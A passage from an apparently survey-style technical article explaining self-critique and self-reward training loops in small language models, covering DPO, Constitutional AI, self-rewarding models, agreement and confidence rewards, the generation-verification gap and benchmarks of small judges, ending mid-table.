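# Self-critique and self-reward loops in small language models

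## How self-critique and self-reward loops work

In self-critique, a language model assesses its own answer, usually so that it can revise it. In a self-reward loop, the model's judgments of its own answers serve as the reward or the labels for another round of training, after which the retrained model answers and judges again. In both cases, the model's judgment replaces one from a person, an answer key or a stronger model, so the method depends on the model telling its better answers from its worse ones more often than chance. Researchers first showed the method working in models of about 52 and 70 billion parameters. It may not carry over to small models, those with up to about 14 billion parameters, because a small model may judge badly on the same questions it answers badly.

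### Models, samples and preference pairs

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and training adjusts them. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly the same compute to pretrain as a 70-billion-parameter model if it is trained on ten times as much text.

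Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. This further training usually begins with instruction tuning, a shorter round of training (fine-tuning) on requests paired with good answers. Instruction tuning also matters for judging, because a request to grade an answer is an instruction too.

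At each step of writing an answer, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Running the same prompt again can therefore give a different answer, and a setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Self-reward loops need this variety because the judge has to choose between different answers.

Two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better, form a preference pair. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. It is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score $r$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

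$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores give a 50% probability that $y_c$ is preferred, a one-point lead for $y_c$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model is then trained to write answers that the preference model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

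Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate preference model. They started from the RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drift, and wrote down the model that maximises it. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which is shortest to state with a symbol $g$ for the gain of an answer:

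$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before the round began. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss falls when the chosen answer has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both gains are 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the model doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, that pair's loss drops to about 0.63.

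The update weights each pair by how far the model's current ranking is from the label, so a pair the model ranks in the opposite order changes the parameters more than one it already ranks in the labeled order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more. The chosen answer $y_c$ is whichever one the judge picked, and the formula has no term for whether that choice was correct.

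### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic built a critique loop to make a harmless assistant without collecting any human labels about harm. They started with an assistant that complied with harmful requests because its training had rewarded only helpfulness.

In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then appends a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Given a second fixed instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The software then discards the first answer and the critique and attaches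 the revision directly to the original prompt. The result has the same form as an ordinary exchange, so it can go through the same steps again.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 730,000 revisions. In each round they picked one of 16 written principles at random and used it to word the instructions. These principles are the "constitution" in the paper's title. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to the prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to harmless requests to keep the new model useful.

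The model judges its answer when it writes the critique. The critique doesn't score or filter anything, so the revisions go into the training data whether or not they improve on the earlier answers. A critique that misses a fault in the answer, or objects to something harmless, does harm by misdirecting the revision. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the revision directly, without a critique. The model still has to judge what to change in that variant, but it doesn't write the judgement down.

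### Scoring answers and pairing the best with the worst

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade answers. They first fine-tuned the base model, Llama 2 70B, on 3,200 human-written examples of requests and answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model produced the grades in the grading examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked the answers as human raters had.

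Suppose the next prompt asks how to keep bread from going stale. The model writes four different answers. It is then given each answer with instructions to award up to five points, one each for relevance, covering much of the question, usefulness, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. The model writes a short justification and a total. Because the totals vary between attempts, it grades every answer three times and the software averages the results. Suppose the averages are 4.33, 3.67, 3.33 and 2.67. The software pairs the highest-scoring answer, labelled "chosen", with the lowest-scoring one, labelled "rejected", and discards the other two. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.

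In the judging step, the model's grades determine every label. DPO then trains the model on the pairs, and the new model repeats the procedure on fresh prompts. Yuan and colleagues call the base model $M_0$ and the fine-tuned one $M_1$. $M_1$'s grades produced 3,964 pairs for training $M_2$, and $M_2$'s grades produced 6,942 for training $M_3$. Any benefit has to come from the generation-verification gap, which is the difference in quality between the answers the judge favours and the average answer.

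### Agreement and confidence as rewards

A model can also supply a reward without writing a verdict. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses agreement among the model's samples as the reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

The model solves a mathematics problem 64 times, and software extracts the final answer from each attempt. The most common answer becomes the label, even if it doesn't have a majority. If 40 attempts end in 12, for example, the label is 12. Each attempt that ends in the label earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.

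Zuo and colleagues keep 32 of the 64 attempts for the update and pass their rewards to an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each attempt, GRPO subtracts the mean reward of all the kept attempts at the same problem and divides the result by their standard deviation. If 20 of the 32 attempts match the label, those 20 each get a value of about +0.8 and the other 12 each get about −1.3. A positive value makes the tokens in an attempt more probable, and a negative value makes them less probable. When all the attempts agree, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

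The vote is the judging step here. If the right answer to the problem is 18, the update still pushes the model towards 12. Drawing more attempts makes the outcome of the vote more stable but cannot correct a wrong answer that the model favours, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified case with two possible answers.

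Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, keep GRPO but replace the vote with a measure of confidence called self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, needs no final answer to extract. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$,

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token given everything before it, $U$ is the uniform distribution that treats all tokens as equally likely, and KL is a standard measure of how far two distributions lie apart. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, an even split would score 0 and a 90–10 split about 0.51. The score of an answer is the average over its tokens. In the main experiments the model writes seven solutions to each problem, and those with above-average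 self-certainty become more probable.

In confidence-based methods, the judging step is just arithmetic on probabilities that the model already computes while writing. Zhao and colleagues justify this by observing that models tend to be less confident on problems they find difficult, and that higher confidence often goes with correct answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) lists several other rewards based on the same premise, including the entropy of single tokens and of whole answers. All of them measure how far the model concentrates its probability on a few outcomes. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares the certainty profiles of several answers to the same question instead of using a plain average.

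### Whose verdict it is

In ordinary RLHF, the judge is a preference model trained on human comparisons and kept frozen while the language model trains. Yuan and colleagues objected that a frozen judge cannot improve, so they had the model being trained act as its own judge. This judge changes every round and can get better, but it can also get worse because no fixed standard constrains it. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) identifies reward accuracy as the difficulty when one model does both jobs. Agreement and confidence rewards change even faster than self-assigned scores, because the software recomputes them from the current model at each update.

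Published self-critique and self-reward loops often depend on other models and on human judgments, despite their names. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a helpful assistant writes, criticises and revises answers, but the fine-tuning is applied to a pretrained model instead of the assistant. In the later stage, a separate "feedback model" picks the less harmful of two answers, and its choices are combined with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings for their grading examples, a fixed model to write new prompts, and Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of training.

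Many small models learn from preference pairs labelled by a much larger model. According to Lambert, most of the popular preference datasets for DPO and related methods now come from a frontier model rating other models' outputs. Good results from such data show that a small model can learn from sound judgments, but not whether it can make them itself.

### Why people want the method in small models

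Small models are attractive partly because they need less memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140. The smaller model fits on one of the 40-gigabyte graphics processors that Zhao and colleagues used, although training it takes several times more memory than storing it. Zuo and colleagues trained only small models, apart from one with 32 billion parameters.

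Outside judgement is also expensive. Bai and colleagues say RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and they wanted to change a model's objective without collecting new ones. Answer keys are cheaper to apply, but someone has to make them. Zhao and colleagues point out that mathematics requires solutions from experts and programming requires thorough test suites. Labels from a larger model avoid both costs, but only for a developer who has access to such a model and can send it the data.

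A model that judges its own answers has to generate a lot of text, which is another reason small size helps. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applies the scoring loop to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 prompts per round, seven answers per prompt and eleven gradings per answer. Each round therefore requires about 385,000 written judgements before the model is trained on them.

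## How accurate a judge must be for a loop to gain

The generation-verification gap limits how much a model can gain from judging its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a quantity that researchers can measure before training.

### The generation-verification gap

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of the answers that a model $\pi$ writes to the prompts of some task. If answers are simply right or wrong, $J(\pi)$ is the model's accuracy. A judge $g$ scores each answer, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each prompt again sum to one, gives a reweighted model $\pi[w]$. The gap is the difference in average quality:

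$$\text{gap}(\pi, g) = J(\pi[w]) - J(\pi)$$

In a self-reward loop, $\pi$ and $g$ are the same model. The weights depend on how the loop uses the scores. A loop that keeps only answers scoring at least 8 out of 10 gives those answers a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ corresponds to a weight of $e^{s/\beta}$ for an answer with score $s$, so a weaker penalty puts more of the weight on the top-scoring answers.

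A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(\pi, g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(\pi[w]) - J_x(\pi)}{U_{\max} - J_x(\pi)}\right]$$

Here $J_x$ is the average quality on prompt $x$ and $U_{\max}$ is the best possible quality. If filtering raises accuracy on a prompt from 30% to 46%, it gains 16 of a possible 70 percentage points, so the relative gap is about 0.23.

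Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement. The answers to a prompt must vary in quality, which rules out greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so repeats the same answer. The weights the judge assigns to the answers must carry information about quality. The retrained model must also reproduce the reweighted answers faithfully. If the model's average quality falls short of theirs by at most $\varepsilon$, it improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Training can also add gains unrelated to judging. In their experiments, two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained more than the gap because fine-tuning had taught them the required answer format.

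For a single prompt, the gap has a short exact form. The average quality after reweighting is $\mathbb{E}[wu]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where $u$ is the quality of an answer and the averages run over the model's own answers to that prompt. Subtracting the original average $\mathbb{E}[u]$ leaves

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

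The gain is positive exactly when weight and quality are positively correlated. Song and colleagues note that if they are positively correlated on every prompt, the overall gap is also positive.

### Filtering right and wrong answers

Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Out of all the answers, it accepts $pr$ that are right and $(1-p)f$ that are wrong. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore $pr/(pr+(1-p)f)$, and subtracting $p$ gives the gain from filtering:

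$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(r-f)}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

Everything here except $r-f$ is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Filtering therefore helps if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and hurts if it accepts them less often. Three judges illustrate this for models that are right 30% and 90% of the time.

| Judge | $r$ | $f$ | Accuracy after filtering, $p=0.3$ | Judge's own accuracy, $p=0.3$ | Accuracy after filtering, $p=0.9$ | Judge's own accuracy, $p=0.9$ |
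|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.80 | 0.40 | 46% | 66% | 95% | 78% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 32% | 90% | 86% |

The lenient judge accepts nearly everything and never improves the answers, while the selective judge does improve them. Yet when 90% of the answers are right, the lenient judge's verdicts are correct 86% of the time, against 78% for the selective judge. A judge's raw accuracy can be high simply because most of the answers are right.

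Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. When 90% of the answers are right, a judge must score above 90% to pass this test. The lenient judge fails, but so does the selective judge, so failing doesn't show that filtering is useless. Balanced accuracy, which Davidson and colleagues report in their experiments, is the average of $r$ and $1-f$. It exceeds 50% exactly when $r$ exceeds $f$, and is 70% for the selective judge and 50% for the other two.

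Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $r/f$. The selective judge doubles them, from 3:7 to 6:7. A stricter judge that accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones quadruples them and brings accuracy to 63%, although it discards 81% of the answers. Doubling the odds adds only a few percentage points of accuracy when they start very low. If a small model gets 5% of some hard questions right, the selective judge raises accuracy among the answers it keeps to less than 10%.

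Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and test whether it predicts the outcome of actual resampling. They paired 12 models as answerers with the same 12 as judges. For each problem, the answerer tried until the judge accepted an attempt, up to ten times. If the judge accepted none, the last attempt counted as the answer. Predicted and measured gains correlated more strongly when the limit was ten attempts than when it was three, as expected, because the formula describes unlimited attempts. With the selective judge and a model that is right 30% of the time, accuracy under this procedure is 38% with two attempts and 42% with three, and it approaches 46% as the number grows.

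More attempts cannot raise that ceiling. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $N \times f$ over $N$ attempts, so an imperfect judge looks almost perfect when $N$ is small, and the ceiling shows only when $N$ is large. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models one imperfect judge on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The ceiling is then much lower for the hard tasks. If the selective judge filters answers to an easy question (90% right) and a hard one (10% right), 95% of the accepted answers are right on the easy question but only 18% on the hard one.

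Taking the majority of several verdicts from the judge does not always help either. It lowers the ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, if a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a majority of three independent verdicts raises these rates to 99% and 90%, and $r/f$ falls from 1.19 to 1.11. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that verdicts on the same answer are not independent, so repetition changes the rates less than this.

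### The same condition in reinforcement learning

The sign of $r-f$ also decides the outcome when verdicts serve as rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a reward of 1 for every accepted answer and 0 for every rejected one. If $q$ is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{r-f}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

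where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. When $r$ exceeds $f$, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and a noisier judge only slows this down. When $f$ exceeds $r$, wrong answers take over. When the two are equal, training has no systematic direction. Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Python programming with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on validation problems rose with $r$ above $f$ and fell with $r$ below it.

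*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with program tests that were already faulty. They passed some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. Wrong programs did not multiply in any of the three families studied. But they declined in only one and stayed level in the other two, whereas the theory predicts that they eventually disappear.

The equation's prediction of perfect accuracy also depends on fixed acceptance rates, but in a self-reward loop the judge changes along with the model. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that $r$ and $f$ may drift, in which case the equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment. The equation also predicts no change at $q=1$, because if the model never writes a right answer to a question, the judge has none to reward.

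Acceptance rates also vary between questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 judges in three domains and found that they accepted right answers more often on easier problems, while how often they rejected wrong answers had no systematic relation to difficulty. So $r$ tends to fall on hard problems without a matching fall in $f$. A judge can separate right answers from wrong ones well on average but fail to do so on the questions where the model most needs help.

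### Ranking answers to the same prompt

Pooling answers from different questions can even make a judge look good when it cannot choose between any two answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the easy question, nine answers are right, and the judge gives all ten a score of 1. On the hard question, one answer is right, and the judge gives all ten a score of 0. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but only 0.5 within each question, the same as guessing.

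The difference comes from which answers the measure compares. The ten right and ten wrong answers form 100 right-wrong pairs. In 82 of these, the two answers belong to different questions, and the scores rank 81 of them correctly. In the other 18, the answers share a question and their scores are tied. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly one half. The paper also notes that an evaluation with one answer per question has no same-question pairs, so its AUROC measures only how well the scores rank questions.

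If a score of 1 counts as acceptance, then $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ over the twenty answers. Filtering seems to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%, but only because it discards the hard question. Training on the filtered data would not help the model answer either question better.

Preference pairs don't offer even this illusory gain, because both answers in a pair come from the same prompt. If slight random variation in the judge's scores breaks the ties, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question are arbitrary picks. On the hard question, 80% of such pairs contain two wrong answers. The other 20% contain the right one, which is labeled "rejected" half the time. The labels are therefore random, even though the original scores have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness across all twenty answers. DPO and GRPO cannot use the information about difficulty in the scores, because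 both use only differences between answers to the same prompt.

The difference is smaller in real data, but it still matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge chose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Coarse scoring caused part of the loss by leaving 67% of the comparisons tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

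The same problem occurs in machine translation. For English-to-German translations, *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that automatic scores generally correlated less with human ratings when the comparison was limited to translations of the same sentence. As a control, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses "sentinel" scores, including one computed from the source sentence alone, which is therefore identical for every translation of that sentence. An evaluation that ranks this score highly is flawed. A judge given the prompt but not the answer would serve the same purpose for language models.

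For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the within-prompt acceptance rates also determine how many preference labels are correct. Suppose a pair has one right and one wrong answer, and the judge's errors on the two are independent. If a coin flip settles ties, the label is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(r-f)$, or 70% for the selective judge. Discarding ties instead, as Yuan and colleagues did with equal scores, raises this to 86% but removes 44% of the pairs. The effect of wrong labels on a preference model also depends on more than their number.

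### Sharpening

A loop without outside feedback cannot give a model information it lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the loop's gains as "sharpening", in which training moves probability towards answers that the model already rates highly but rarely writes. In their theory, the rating is the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A fully sharpened model always gives the most likely answer under $\pi_{\text{base}}$, written $y^\star(x)$.

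Ordinary decoding can miss a model's most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a 6% answer. The probability of a given answer is easy to compute, but finding the most likely of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

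The remedy is to draw many answers and train on the likeliest one drawn. How many the method needs depends on what Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. A few prompts where the likeliest answer has a low probability can account for most of the coefficient. If the likeliest answer has a probability of one half on half of the prompts and one in a thousand on the rest, the coefficient is 501. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this sampling requirement, but only under extra assumptions about the model's structure.

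These theorems are about reaching the likeliest answer, which Huang and colleagues openly assume is also a good one. If that assumption fails on a prompt, sharpening makes the model more likely to give a bad answer. With log-probability as the reward and a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, ideal training would square every probability and rescale the results to sum to one. A wrong answer at 60% would rise to 69%, and a right one at 40% would fall to 31%.

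The theory implies that accuracy plateaus, but it doesn't describe how accuracy changes before then. Once the model puts all its probability on one answer per prompt, its answers no longer vary, so further selection has no effect. Accuracy then equals the share of prompts on which the starting model's most likely answer was right. If that share is 60%, a model that began at 50% accuracy gains ten percentage points, and one that began at 65% loses five.

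Experiments partly support the assumption. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from several models, most of them small, and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This beat random sampling for every combination of model and task, and it beat greedy decoding for some. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters), they attribute this to a weak model whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. The models almost always wrote at least one right answer in 50 attempts, so their ability to pick it out was what limited accuracy.

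Huang and colleagues also trained two small models on the selected answers. Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) became 19% more accurate on competition mathematics, relative to its greedy answers before training, but less than 2% more accurate on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they chose combinations that had already looked promising without training and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

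### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, do describe the path. They track the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, $U_s$ (the solver), and about the best of several answers after the model has judged them, $U_v$ (the verifier). Uncertainty is the negative log-probability of the answer, so lower is better. The difference $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both:

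$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the solver and verifier improve ($\beta$ is not the drift penalty here), and $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the difference between their uncertainties drives that improvement. Both uncertainties then approach a limit exponentially, and the difference settles at $b/k$. Suppose $b = 0$, the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.6, and the solver improves three times as fast as the verifier. The solver's uncertainty falls by 0.6 and the verifier's by 0.2, so they meet at 0.4 and progress stops.

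The plateau follows from assuming that the verifier starts ahead and the solver improves faster. If the verifier improved faster, the difference would widen and the equations would have no plateau. Sun and colleagues present the model as a description borrowed from physics and do not derive it from how networks learn. I find it hard to believe the model's implication that, with the verifier still starting at 0.6, a worse solver that starts at 1.2 finishes at 0.3, ahead of the solver that started at 1.0. This happens in the model because a wider difference keeps both improving for longer.

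Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training of Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This is a weak test, since such flexible curves fit most quantities that fall and level off. Using uncertainty as the measure is a bigger problem, because the software picks the best answer by dropping those the model scored badly and then taking the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The verifier's uncertainty will therefore usually be lower than the solver's even if the scores are worthless, and training on confident answers will lower uncertainty whether or not they are right. Accuracy also rose from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics, but this was on the training problems. Song and colleagues, who measured the gap by correct answers, also saw it shrink to almost nothing within two or three rounds.

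### Whether checking is easier than answering

Neither theory shows that a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. Sun and colleagues assume it. Huang and colleagues give an argument from computational complexity, but only the probability the model assigns to an answer is easy to check in their setting, and that probability can be high for a common misconception.

The complexity argument also applies only to some tasks. Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational gaps, as in puzzles whose solutions are easier to verify than to find, from factual gaps, where answers are easier to recognise than to recall, and aesthetic gaps, where good writing is easier to appreciate than to produce. A puzzle that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a given model to check, as Song and colleagues found for most models on small Sudokus. They found almost no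 gap at any model size on trivia questions, where a model without the relevant knowledge has little to check an answer against.

Davidson and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result for facts. They fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. All of them learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer themselves. But the researchers supplied the candidate answers in these tests, whereas a model in a self-reward loop has to generate its own. If it never writes the name of the cure, $p$ is zero and so is the gain, however well it would have recognised the name. After retraining on changed facts, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but they accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them, so their verdicts could not separate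 the two.

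## Tests of small models judging other models' answers

Most measurements of how well small models tell better answers from worse ones come from benchmarks in which a model judges other models' answers. These benchmarks differ most in whether the judge sees a reference answer.

Suppose a student's solution to an arithmetic problem ends in 42 and the right answer is 45. In reference-based judging, the prompt includes the right answer, so the judge only has to check whether the solution ends in 45. In reference-free judging, the judge gets only the problem and the solution, so it has to spot the mistake or solve the problem itself. A self-reward loop is reference-free, since a developer who had the reference answers could train on those instead.

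### Comparing an answer with a reference

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two "student" models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered the questions in eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge then read the question, the reference answer and the student's solution, and called the solution correct or incorrect. Software determined the true verdict by comparing the student's final answer with the answer key. Most judges did the task twice, once with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and once with up to 8,192 tokens so that they could reason first. Each setting had 64,824 judgments.

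Accuracy rose steeply with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Llama-3.2-1B was right 43% of the time with quick verdicts and 66% after reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B scored 68% and 76%, Qwen3-1.7B 84% and 86%, and Qwen3-4B 88% both ways. Qwen3-14B scored 90% with quick verdicts and 88% after reasoning. The model family mattered too, as Qwen2.5-7B scored only 77% with quick verdicts, less than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

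These figures are less impressive when compared with accepting every solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that would have scored about 89%, because the two students were right 95% and 82% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B scored 89% with quick verdicts and 95% after reasoning, so it beat accepting everything only when it reasoned first. Llama-3.2-1B scored 32% with quick verdicts. Since about 89% of the solutions were right, it must have accepted only 23% to 35% of the right ones. Qwen3-14B scored 99%, making about a tenth as many errors as accepting everything would.

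For the three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, 60–65% of the mistakes in quick verdicts came from accepting wrong answers. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) had the highest overall accuracy, 89.55%. If 75% of the students' answers were right, it would have accepted about 95% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones. A filter with those rates multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 3.6, which is more than enough for a loop to improve the model. But Phi-4 was given the reference answer when it judged.

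The levelling-off above 4 billion parameters may partly result from the test itself. On HellaSwag, where the student chooses how a passage continues, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% after reasoning. A judge that has been told the right option doesn't need common sense to compare it with the student's choice, though Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the task demands. The similar scores suggest a shared cause in the data, such as final answers misread by the software, which counts an answer as wrong whenever it fails to extract one. Combining judges hardly helped, as the best majority vote of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone.

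Reasoning made some judges worse at mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 96% to 86% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Laddha and colleagues found that its mistakes were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the working and accepted it. Reasoning helped a great deal on other tasks. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

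The wording of the instructions also changed some judges' standards. When told to be lenient and give partial credit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy with quick verdicts fell from 87% to 77%. A strict persona made Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) reject more correct solutions after reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point under either persona. A developer who builds a loop on a judge like the first two would therefore have to test the prompt as well as the model.

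### Scoring open-ended answers

Laddha and colleagues left judging correctness without a reference answer to future work, but they also had the 16 judges score open-ended writing, which has no answer key. For SummEval, the judges rated 1,600 article summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of human experts. For MT-Bench, the judges rated the overall quality of 80 conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, instead of people. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

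| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy with reference, after reasoning | SummEval rank correlation | MT-Bench rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 76% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
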